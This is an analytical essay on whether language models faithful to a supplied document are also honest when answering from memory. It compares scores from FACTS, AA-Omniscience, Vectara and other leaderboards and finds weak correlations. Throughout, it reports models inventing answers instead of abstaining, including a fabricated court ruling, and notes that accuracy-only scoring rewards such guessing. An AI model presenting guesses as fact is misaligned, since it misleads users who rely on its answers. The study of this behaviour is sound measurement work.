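# Does faithfulness to a given source predict honesty when no source is given?

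## What are faithfulness to a source and honesty without one, and how are they measured?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes make claims that neither their source material nor the facts support. Researchers call this hallucination. They test for it both when the model works from a document the user supplies and when it has only what it learned from the very large collections of writing it was trained on.

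A model can do well when it is given a source and badly when it is not. Suppose a lawyer gives a model a contract and asks for a summary, and every sentence of the summary matches a clause of the contract. The lawyer then asks, with no document attached, whether any court has ruled on a similar termination clause. The model gives the case name, court and year of a ruling that does not exist. The accurate summary was a reason to trust the second answer only if models that are faithful to a source also tend to be honest without one. Testing this requires a definition of both.

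### Terms

Summarising the contract is a grounded task, meaning the model must work from a supplied document. The question about rulings is a closed-book question, which the model must answer without a document or search. It can draw only on its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and holds in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Faithfulness is how well the supplied source supports an output, whether or not the source is true. Factuality is how well an output agrees with the facts. For example, a leaflet might say, "The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973. Sydney is the capital of Australia." The second sentence is wrong. A model summarising the leaflet could write a sentence that is both faithful and factual, faithful but not factual, factual but not faithful, or neither.

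| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the leaflet | The Opera House opened in 1973. | Sydney is the capital of Australia. |
| Unfaithful to the leaflet | The Danish architect Jørn Utzon designed the Opera House. | The Opera House has a twin in Melbourne. |

The sentence about the capital is faithful to the leaflet but false. The sentence about Utzon is true, but it is unfaithful because the leaflet names no architect. A model can also be unfaithful but right when it corrects its source, for example by writing that the capital is Canberra. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of annotated summaries, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. Under its definition, a summary that calls water odourless is a hallucination, even though it is correct.

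Honesty is saying what one believes and not claiming knowledge one lacks. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) divides it into self-knowledge, which is knowing what one does and does not know, and self-expression, which is conveying that knowledge faithfully. An honest model can therefore be wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that many tests presented as measuring honesty measure accuracy instead. The invented court ruling is a failure of factuality, but it is a failure of honesty only if something inside the model marked the answer as doubtful and the model still presented it as fact. When a model is wrong but internally fully confident, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls the error an "honest mistake", which only more knowledge can fix.

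Abstention is declining to answer or saying that one does not know. It is the simplest honest response to a gap in knowledge, but it discards any partial knowledge the model has. Yona and colleagues prefer that the model give its best answer with a hedge that matches its internal uncertainty. They call this "faithful uncertainty", where "faithful" does not refer to a source document. Grading only for correctness gives no credit for such hedging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) likewise criticizes most hallucination research for scoring confident and hedged errors the same. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

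### Competing labels for hallucination

The literature classifies hallucinations in at least two ways, and the categories do not match. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a hallucination intrinsic when a summary misrepresents material in the document, and extrinsic when it adds material that a reader could not infer from the document. Both labels depend only on the document, not on whether the summary is true, so the paper uses a further term, "factual hallucination", for correct information that the document lacks.

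Other researchers distinguish faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input, from factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, still uses this distinction. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, compares it with the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction and finds that they overlap, with "intrinsic" close to "faithfulness" and "extrinsic" close to "factuality". The terms are not interchangeable, because the sentence about Utzon is an extrinsic hallucination by the 2020 definition but is factually correct.

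In *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose keeping the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changing what the output is compared with. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. They leave factuality out of the definition because judging it requires an authority outside the model. In their example, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. That has been false since the Paris games of 2024, but it is consistent with the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination. They do count a fluent description of "Storyhouse", a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

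Bang and colleagues argue for the change because the remedies differ. Abstaining when unsure removes hallucinations without adding knowledge, whereas looking things up adds knowledge. Outsiders can seldom inspect training data, so Bang and colleagues use two stand-ins. They write questions from Wikipedia pages, assuming that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, and they ask about invented animals, products and businesses that no training data could describe. Their definition also doesn't count it as a hallucination when a model repeats a falsehood that is common in its training data. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) instead marked answers against authoritative publications in *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book benchmark.

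The training-data definition has some appeal for a study of honesty, since it concerns what the model could have known, regardless of how the world has since changed. But it does not establish what the model believes, because the model may not have learned a fact that occurs in its training data.

### True additions in summaries

Many summaries fall in the unfaithful-but-true cell of the table. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators judge one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems and by the BBC's own journalists. Of the best system's summaries, 26.9% were faithful. Another 7.8% contained something the article did not support, yet all three annotators judged them factual. The journalists' summaries were no more faithful, since people who know a subject add context. Unsupported material appeared in 76.9% of them, and the researchers presumed it to be true.

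Current models also write summary sentences that the document supports only when combined with outside knowledge. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 summary sentences and classed such cases as "Out-Dependent". In one example, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader can confirm this only by knowing that Masters winners receive a green jacket. About 9% of sentences fell into this class, and roughly 15% were plainly unfaithful. For GPT-5, the plainly unfaithful share was 6%.

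How a grader treats these sentences can change how models rank. Bao and colleagues labeled a hallucination "benign" if world knowledge or common sense supports it. On their deliberately hard passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a hallucination rate of 62% and ranks fifth of ten models when benign cases are not counted as errors. When they are counted, its rate rises to 84% and it ranks seventh. Counting such cases as errors can also lower human writers' scores. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) examines one dataset in which human summaries score below the average of five models when the checker uses only the source, but their scores recover when it can also use outside knowledge.

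Automatic judges often fail to make this distinction. *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested them on correct summaries to which it added either a true description of something named in the summary (Belfast, "a city of the United Kingdom") or a false one ("a city in America"). The paper calls this setting mixed-context because a judge needs both the document and knowledge of the world. GPT-4o had to sort 1,336 summaries into those with no addition, a true addition or a false addition. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing, and the true additions caused the most difficulty.

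Qi and colleagues assume that the source document is correct, as do Ding and colleagues. This is reasonable for news summaries, but it rules out outputs that are faithful to the source but false. Tests that rely on this assumption therefore cannot show what a model does when the source is wrong.

### Scoring a grounded test

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical measure of faithfulness to a source, the grounded part of the FACTS suite. People wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces) in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Each prompt tells the model to use only the document. Two other language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then judge each response. A judge passes a response only if the prompt supports every claim in it that needs support. The score is the share of responses that pass, averaged over the two judges.

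A model could score well under this rule by saying almost nothing. If asked why revenue fell in the third quarter, it might reply that the company faced challenges, which no document would contradict. The judges therefore also check whether the response meets the request, and they fail evasive responses.

The all-or-nothing rule is strict on long answers. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, a response with twenty claims passes only about two times in three. The judges are also not very reliable. On 320 responses that humans had rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the humans on 76% and GPT-5 on 72%, while a judge that passed everything would have agreed on about 79%. Cheng and colleagues chose these two judges because they scored higher than the alternatives on a measure that gives supported and unsupported responses equal weight.

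### Scoring a closed-book test

A closed-book test needs a reference answer for each question and a grader, usually another language model, that compares the tested model's answer with the reference. The main grades are correct, wrong and abstained. FACTS adds "unknown", for answers the grader cannot classify. AA-Omniscience, with 6,000 questions in 42 topics, adds "partially correct", for an answer such as 25 where the reference is 24.8. Models taking AA-Omniscience are also told beforehand that abstaining is better than being wrong.

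In the formulas, c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers and a the number of abstentions. The table applies the usual formulas to three imaginary models, each given 100 questions, with no partially correct answers. Model A gets 50 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 20. Model B gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Model C abstains on all 100.

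| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + i + a) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Attempted accuracy | c / (c + p + i) | 62.5% | 50% | undefined |
| Wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate | i / (p + i + a) | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Omniscience Index | 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | 20 | 0 | 0 |

A and B have the same accuracy, although B bluffs on every question it cannot answer. They differ in attempted accuracy, which is the share of correct answers among the questions a model chose to answer. They also differ in the wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate, which is the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly. For A, this is 30 out of 50. The Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as zero, so B and a model that never answers both score zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge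 this and note that a model that never answered would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested.

Papers use similar names for different measures. Jackson and colleagues call the wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate the "hallucination rate", which is 60% for model A. Bang and colleagues use nearly the same name for the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which for the same answers is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

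Of these measures, the wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate is the closest to measuring honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. A more accurate model can have a higher rate. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 had 39% accuracy and a rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a rate of 26%. But the rate cannot distinguish a bluff from an honest mistake. *BeHonest* (2024) tries to get closer to measuring honesty by first estimating what the model knows. It asks the model the same question repeatedly and looks at how much the answers vary. Its self-knowledge rate is the share of all questions that the model either knew and answered correctly or didn't know and declined. If A knew the answers to all 50 questions it got right, and didn't know the answers to 15 of the 20 it declined, its rate would be 65%.

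Calibration requires a confidence figure for each answer. To compute the expected calibration error, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n the number of answers in all. Suppose model A gave 40 of its 80 answers with 90% confidence and got 30 of them right, and gave the other 40 with 60% confidence and got 20 right. The gaps are 15 and 10 percentage points, and the error is 12.5 points.

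A low calibration error is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can have one even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If A had given 62.5% confidence to each of its 80 answers, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would not show which 30 were wrong. Yona and colleagues call the ability to separate them discrimination. A common measure of it is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For factual questions, they find published values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by abstention means losing 52% of the correct answers. A model that bluffs may therefore be indifferent to the truth, or it may be unable to withhold its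 wrong answers without also withholding too many correct ones.

Hallucination counts also depend on the rule the grader uses to compare an answer with the reference. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two rules. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual-correctness rule, it is a hallucination only if some claim contradicts the reference or is specific and false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore a hallucination only under the faithfulness rule. The researchers collected 900 closed-book answers from three small models, had people label them for factual correctness, and then had language models grade them. With a prompt based on the faithfulness rule, GPT-5.4 flagged 381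 answers that the human annotator had accepted and missed 4 that the annotator had rejected. With a prompt based on the factual-correctness rule, it wrongly flagged 76 and missed 47. The change of prompt affected Claude Opus 4.7 far less, reducing its wrongly flagged answers from 84 to 54.

A closed-book test graded by the faithfulness rule partly measures faithfulness again, with the reference answer in place of the document. If adding a true detail that is missing from the reference text lowers a model's score on both the closed-book and grounded tests, some of the agreement between the two scores comes from the grading rule.

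### What a correlation across models can show

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two scores follow a straight line across several models. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, at 0 they have no linear relation, and at −1 one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. A rank correlation does the same for the order of the models. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that a straight line through the other accounts for. A high r would help a buyer estimate a model's closed-book score from its grounded score, provided the model resembles those in the sample. It would not show that the two abilities share a cause inside the model or that training one improves the other, since larger and newer models might simply do better at everything. With few models, r is also imprecise. An r of 0.5 from 15 models is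 compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true value from about 0 to 0.8, and that range assumes the models are independent, which several versions from one company are not. A lower wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate is better, so r will be negative if more faithful models tend to have lower rates.

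## Do models that keep to a source also answer truthfully from memory?

The cleanest comparison comes from giving the same models both kinds of test. Google DeepMind (2025) released such a pair in December 2025 as part of the FACTS Benchmark Suite, which it runs with Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. FACTS Grounding is the document test with the all-or-nothing scoring rule, and FACTS Parametric is a closed-book test. Cheng and colleagues report results on both for 15 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They wrote that a model that excels at summarising a document may struggle to answer from memory, and vice versa.

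### The two FACTS tests

The grounded prompts ask for summaries, rewrites and answers to questions about a document. One gives a text on how US appeals courts treat federal marijuana prosecutions and asks what the First Circuit concluded. Another gives a French hospital's study of pregnancy after 40 and asks for the outcomes across three kinds of complication. The prompt writers had to avoid tasks that needed creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or guesses about an author's intent. So when a model fails, it is usually because it added or distorted something or dodged the request, rather than because it lacked a specialist skill.

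The closed-book test has 2,104 short questions, half of them public, such as "Who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*?" (Tommy Morgan) and "What is the boiling point of triphosgene?" (206 °C). Cheng and colleagues started with questions that many users had shown an interest in and selected those on less common topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a search tool, then proposed an answer to each, and the researchers kept a question only if a Wikipedia page supported that answer. They then tested five open-weight models (models anyone can download) on the questions without search and removed every question that any of them answered correctly. Three human annotators checked the remaining questions.

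Every answer is on Wikipedia, so it was probably in the models' training data. But the filtering kept only questions that five capable models all missed, so most models will fail to recall many of the answers. The test is therefore useful for studying honesty, because it produces many cases in which a model must either admit it doesn't know or guess.

The table lists the models from best to worst grounded, with all figures in percent. The first four columns of scores come from the paper. The last follows from them. For o3, an OpenAI model, 57.1% of answers were correct and 1.9% were abstentions, which leaves 41.0% wrong. Dividing this by the 42.9% that o3 did not get right gives a wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate of 96%. (This counts as wrong the few answers that the grader could not classify.)

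| Model | Grounding | Closed-book accuracy | Attempted accuracy | Abstained | Wrong instead of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 64.5 | 1.9 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 32.3 | 5.1 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 64.3 | 13.3 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 77.6 | 1.4 | 94 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 35.5 | 14.0 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8 | 29.0 | 42.2 | 31.3 | 56 |
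| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 49.6 | 67.6 | 20 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 45.1 | 43 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 | 33.2 | 47.4 | 29.9 | 55 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 63.6 | 7.9 | 81 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 48.7 | 11.3 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 53.6 | 3.8 | 92 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 83 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 1.9 | 96 |
| o4 mini | 29.3 | 20.5 | 22.9 | 10.5 | 87 |

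The published margins of error on the grounding and accuracy scores are about two or three points, far smaller than most differences between models. Chance in the selection of questions therefore explains little of the scatter.

### Grounding and knowledge

The correlation coefficient compares each model's distance from the average on one test with its distance from the average on the other:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

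Here x is a model's grounding score and y is its closed-book accuracy, with averages x̄ = 55.6 and ȳ = 40.1. Gemini 3 Pro is 13.4 points above average on grounding and 36.3 above on closed-book accuracy, which adds 484 to the numerator. o3 is 19.4 points below average on grounding and 17.0 above on closed-book accuracy, which subtracts 330. Over all 15 models, the numerator is 1,143 and the two sums under the square root are 2,371 and 5,162, so r is about 0.33.

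The same calculation for the other two closed-book measures gives the following.

| Closed-book measure | r with grounding | 95% interval | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.33 | −0.2 to 0.7 | 11% |
| Attempted accuracy | 0.45 | −0.1 to 0.8 | 20% |
| Wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate | −0.11 | −0.6 to 0.4 | 1% |

Models with higher grounding scores are somewhat more accurate from memory, but the relation is weak, and 15 models are too few to rule out no relation. If we guess the average accuracy from memory for every model, the typical error is about 19.2 points. If we instead predict each model's accuracy from its grounding score, using the best straight line through the data, the typical error falls only to 18.8.

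Comparing the models in pairs gives a similar result without assuming a linear relationship. Among the 105 possible pairs of the fifteen models, the one that keeps to its source better is also more accurate from memory in 62 pairs (59%), compared with about half expected by chance.

The result also depends on which models are in the sample. Removing o3 raises r to 0.48, and removing o4 mini lowers it to 0.21. Without Google's three models, all of which score at least 69 on grounding, r drops to 0.08. Most of the small correlation with accuracy comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which do well on both grounding and accuracy. Google also built the suite, and Gemini models serve as judges in it, so faults in the judging could also affect the correlation.

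Grounding does not correlate strongly with the other FACTS tests either, so its low correlation with closed-book accuracy is not specific to that pair. The correlation is about 0.4 with a test of questions about images and about 0.2 with a test in which models use a search engine. Closed-book accuracy correlates at about 0.5 with each of those two tests.

Attempted accuracy has the highest correlation of the three, partly because it doesn't count abstentions as errors. GPT-5 mini, for example, is slightly above average on grounding. Its closed-book accuracy is among the lowest, but it is right on half the questions it answers, which is also slightly above average. However, attempted accuracy reflects both knowledge and caution, since a model can raise it by learning more facts or by answering only the questions it is likely to get right.

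### Grounding and abstention

Of the three measures, the wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate bears most directly on honesty because it excludes the questions a model got right. An honest model that knows little would have low accuracy, while a knowledgeable model could have high accuracy even if it made up an answer whenever it didn't know one.

The rate is also the closest counterpart to the grounded test, in which a model has to avoid asserting what the document does not support. On a closed-book question that it cannot answer, it has to avoid asserting what its memory does not support. Yet r is only −0.11, and the better-grounded model has the lower rate in just 56 of the 105 pairs. If models differed in one general disposition to hold back unsupported claims, the better-grounded models should have clearly lower rates, and r should be well below zero.

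That near-zero figure combines two different patterns. Google's three Gemini models are among the four best grounded, yet when they can't answer a question correctly, they guess rather than abstain at least 93% of the time. Among the other 12 models, those that keep to a document do tend to abstain more (r = −0.54, 95% interval about −0.85 to 0.05). This is weak evidence, because anyone who looks for a group of models to remove after seeing the results can usually find one that changes them. But it shows that whether the relation appears can depend on one developer's models. A buyer who relied on the pattern among the 12 would have misjudged all three Gemini models.

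FACTS also rewards guessing. Its main measure is plain accuracy, which scores a wrong answer the same as an abstention, so guessing is the best strategy, as Cheng and colleagues point out. A developer that tunes its models for such scores will produce models that seldom abstain, however closely they keep to documents. The rate also combines honest mistakes with bluffs.

One way to check whether the FACTS rates reflect lasting habits is to compare them with rates on AA-Omniscience, the closed-book benchmark where models are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. Jackson and colleagues found rates of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4 on AA-Omniscience, compared with 70% and 81% on FACTS. For Claude 4.1 Opus, they report an accuracy of 36% and an Omniscience Index of 4.8. These figures imply that it answered about 31% of the questions wrongly, or about 49% of those it didn't get right,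 which is close to its 55% rate on FACTS. Claude 4.1 Opus has the lowest rate of the three on both tests, but GPT-5 has the highest on AA-Omniscience and Grok 4 has the highest on FACTS. The questions, the instructions and perhaps the model settings differ between the tests, and a rate from one closed-book test is only a rough guide even to the rate on another.

### Three models that break the pattern

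o3 ranks fourth of 15 on closed-book accuracy and second from last on grounding. It pulls the correlation with accuracy down more than any other model. In its restraint, however, o3 is consistent. It often departs from a document, and from memory it answers nearly everything, abstaining on 1.9% of the questions. It knows a great deal and rarely holds back, so it is an exception to the idea that faithful models know more and fits the idea that faithful models are more cautious.

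Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the opposite pattern, which is more troubling for anyone who takes a grounded score as a sign of honesty. It ties with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro for second place when answering from a document. From memory, it answers 95 of every 100 questions and gets about 64 of the 100 wrong, and few models on the list give more false answers.

Accuracy can be misleading because it doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. GPT-5 mini's accuracy of 16.0% is almost the same as Grok 4 Fast's 15.8%, but out of 100 questions GPT-5 mini gives about 16 wrong answers and Grok 4 Fast about 70. GPT-5 mini abstains on the other 68 or so, and its wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate of 20% is by far the lowest in the table. Only half of the answers it gives are right, so it is not especially good at picking out what it knows. Its grounding score of 58.3 is unremarkable and would not lead a buyer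 to expect the most cautious of the 15 models.

Grounding and closed-book performance also don't always improve together across successive versions from the same developer. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude 4.5 Opus, grounding rose from 54.8 to 62.1, while closed-book accuracy fell from 33.2 to 30.6 and abstentions fell by half. Of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining rose from 55% to 80%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores higher than Claude 4 Sonnet on both grounding and closed-book accuracy but is more prone to guess. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, grounding fell five points and closed-book accuracy rose 13. Developers change many things between versions, so these comparisons can't identify causes, but they show that a model can improve on a grounded test while becoming less cautious when it answers from memory.

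### A second ranking, and a disagreement about faithfulness

The University of Hong Kong (HKU) published a ranking that also scores the same models on both abilities. One score is for avoiding factual hallucination, and the other is for avoiding "faithful" hallucination, meaning departures from the input. Across the 17 top-ranked entries, the correlation (r) between the two scores is about 0.28, close to the FACTS figure. The correlation is probably higher across the full list, because HKU ranks models by the average of the two scores. A model with a low score on one can reach the top only if it has a high score on the other, which lowers the correlation among the top entries.

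o3 gets 100 out of 100 for faithfulness from HKU but ranks second from last on grounding in FACTS. The smaller o4 mini gets 96 from HKU and ranks last in FACTS.

Seven models appear in both rankings: GPT-5, Grok 4, o3, o4 mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. HKU's factual marks agree fairly well with FACTS closed-book accuracy (r about 0.66, using GPT-5's "Thinking" entry), but its faithfulness marks do not agree with FACTS grounding scores (r about −0.32). Seven models are too few to establish much, and HKU's faithfulness marks are coarse, since every one is a multiple of four, as they would be if the test had only 25 items. Even so, a grounding score that does not predict results on another faithfulness test is a poor basis for predicting honesty from memory. The disagreement also makes o3's status as an outlier less certain, because it may reflect how FACTS measures grounding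 rather than how o3 generally treats a source.

### Vectara's summaries against AA-Omniscience

For newer models, the best-known measures come from two organisations. Vectara, which sells tools for answering questions from documents, has ranked models on summarising since 2023. In late 2025 it replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700. These run up to 32,000 tokens each and cover subjects from sport to law and medicine. About half are simple, such as a news story about panic attacks, and half are difficult, such as a manual for a processor's start-up settings.

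Vectara prompts each model to summarise a passage in at most a fifth of its original length, without inference or outside knowledge. The prompt also includes a sentence the model can use to decline if the text is unusable. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score under 0.5. The rate excludes refusals, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

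Pairing this with AA-Omniscience tests restraint more fairly than FACTS does in one respect, because both prompts encourage the model to hold back. One forbids outside knowledge, and the other says that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Lower rates are better on both, so r should be positive if models that show one kind of restraint also tend to show the other.

It is hard to match models across the two boards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, prints results from both but warns that their scales are not directly comparable. It lists the 15 best models on Vectara's board, with rates from 1.8% to 5.4%, and 26 models on AA-Omniscience, with rates from 22% to 94%. Only DeepSeek V3.2 appears on both lists, and its Vectara result is for an experimental build. The Vectara list includes many small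 models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4 (3.7%), Google's Gemma 3 12B (4.4%) and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (4.8%), while the AA-Omniscience list consists largely of newer flagship models.

A few more pairs come from Vectara's account of the new board's launch and from results on the first version of AA-Omniscience. I calculated the AA-Omniscience rate for Gemini 3 Pro from figures published in early 2026 by Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark. The model had an accuracy of 56% and an index of 16, so 40% of its answers were wrong, out of the 44% that were not right.

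| Model | Hallucination rate in summaries | Wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | about 91% |
| gpt-oss-120b | over 10% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | over 10% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | over 10% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.3% | 82% |

DeepSeek's model hallucinated in at most about half as many summaries as the other models, but it guessed as readily as GPT-5 and more readily than Grok 4. Five pairs are too few for a useful correlation, and three of the rates are known only to be above 10%.

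A larger sample has to include figures that other sites have copied from the leaderboards. Such sites, including CodingFleet (2026), which reproduces Vectara's results as of May 2026, give rates for 11 of the 26 AA-Omniscience models in the AI Index. Across these 11 models, r is about −0.33, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.8 to 0.3. The estimate is negative, whereas a shared restraint would produce a positive correlation, but the interval easily includes zero. The sample does not support a strong positive relation, though it is too small and too dependent on copied figures to rule out a modest one.

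It is easy to make errors when matching models with their scores. CodingFleet uses one Qwen model's score for its successor, which it notes, and lists Gemini 3 Flash among the models that Vectara had not yet tested on the new articles. Gemini 3 Flash has one of the highest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, 92%, so its absence removes an informative case. The AI Index describes Vectara's articles as CNN and *Daily Mail* stories, but its 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the rate that Vectara reported for the new, broader set. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the reasoning version of Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 49% implied by Jackson and colleagues' figures.

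### Newer models

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its benchmark, which lowered most models' index scores. Results from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* therefore cannot be compared directly with the rates above. In the new version, a model can still know more than another and guess wrongly far more often. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46. This implies that it answers about 22% of all questions wrongly, or about 69% of those it does not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index with 54 and answers wrongly on only 11% of the questions it does not get right, which implies an accuracy of about 59% and about five wrong answers per 100 questions.

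Google's recent models also show that abstention can change a lot while knowledge stays about the same. In early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had nearly equal accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 56% and 55%. The gap was also small on the FACTS closed-book test, where Cheng and colleagues found 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported 78.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But among the questions each model didn't answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining fell from about 91% to 50%.

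On the new version of the benchmark, another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, at 4%. The new version uses a different set of questions, which may explain part of this further fall. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because the revision removed easy questions.

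## Could general ability or faulty tests explain the pattern?

Across the 15 FACTS models, grounding correlates weakly with accuracy from memory (r about 0.33) and hardly at all with how often models answer wrongly instead of abstaining (r about −0.11). The first correlation may exist only because more capable models do better at everything, in which case a faithfulness score adds nothing to a general ability test. The second may be near zero only because the tests are too noisy to show a strong relation.

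### Model size as a common cause

Older models offer a good test of the first possibility because they differ so much in ability. In *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024) tested 20 downloadable models on 15 tasks and sorted the tasks into two groups. The faithfulness group includes summarising news articles, answering questions about a passage and following detailed instructions. The factuality group has three sets of closed-book questions, a test of common misconceptions and two tests in which the model judges whether a statement is true. A model's score for each group is its average over that group's tasks.

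The paper's two main tables give faithfulness and factuality scores for 17 models, and the scores correlate at 0.66 (95% interval about 0.3 to 0.9), twice the FACTS figure. But the models range from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and the five with fewer than 3 billion all score below average on both measures.

A common cause of this kind can create a correlation by itself. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more reading lessons. If two scores are related only through a third quantity, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with that quantity. Here the logarithm of model size correlates at 0.615 with faithfulness and 0.715 with factuality. Size alone would therefore produce a correlation of 0.615 × 0.715, or 0.44, two-thirds of the observed 0.66.

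Comparing only models of similar size should weaken the correlation, just as comparing only children in the same class would weaken the link between foot size and reading ability. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Among the 12 models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, r is 0.38. This narrower comparison is closer to the choice most buyers face, since few are deciding between a leading model and one a hundredth of its size.

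The drop to 0.38 probably exaggerates the role of size, because one of the six factuality tests seems to be faulty. Llama-2-13B beats the smaller Falcon-7B on two sets of closed-book questions, by 32% to 22% and by 31% to 22%. But it scores only 9% on a third set, TriviaQA, where Falcon-7B scores 59%. The other Llama-2 models also score 9% or 10%. The grading requires an exact match, so these models most likely phrased their answers in a way the grader rejected. Without TriviaQA, r rises to 0.76 across all 17 models and to 0.59 across the 12 of similar size.

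Size therefore accounts for part of the link but probably not all of it. Models of the same size differ in how well their developers trained them, so some of the remaining correlation may still reflect general ability. Hong and colleagues also found that models resemble others in their family, so the 17 models are not independent. None of the factuality tests gives credit for abstaining, so even a solid correlation would link faithfulness to knowledge rather than to honesty.

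### Making a model larger and tuning it

Comparing models from the same family removes many of the differences between developers. The table shows how the two scores changed when a developer made a model larger and when someone tuned a base model, usually on examples of instructions and good responses.

| Change | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| **Larger model** | | |
| GPT-Neo, 125M to 2.7B | +2.2 | +4.9 |
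| Bloom, 560M to 7.1B | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-2, 7B to 13B | +1.8 | +4.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat, 7B to 13B | +3.6 | +2.1 |
| **Tuned model** | | |
| Llama-2-7B to its Chat version | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama-2-7B to Vicuna | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Llama-2-13B to its Chat version | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral-7B to its Instruct version | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Mistral-7B to Zephyr | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Mistral-7B to OpenHermes | +5.3 | +2.0 |
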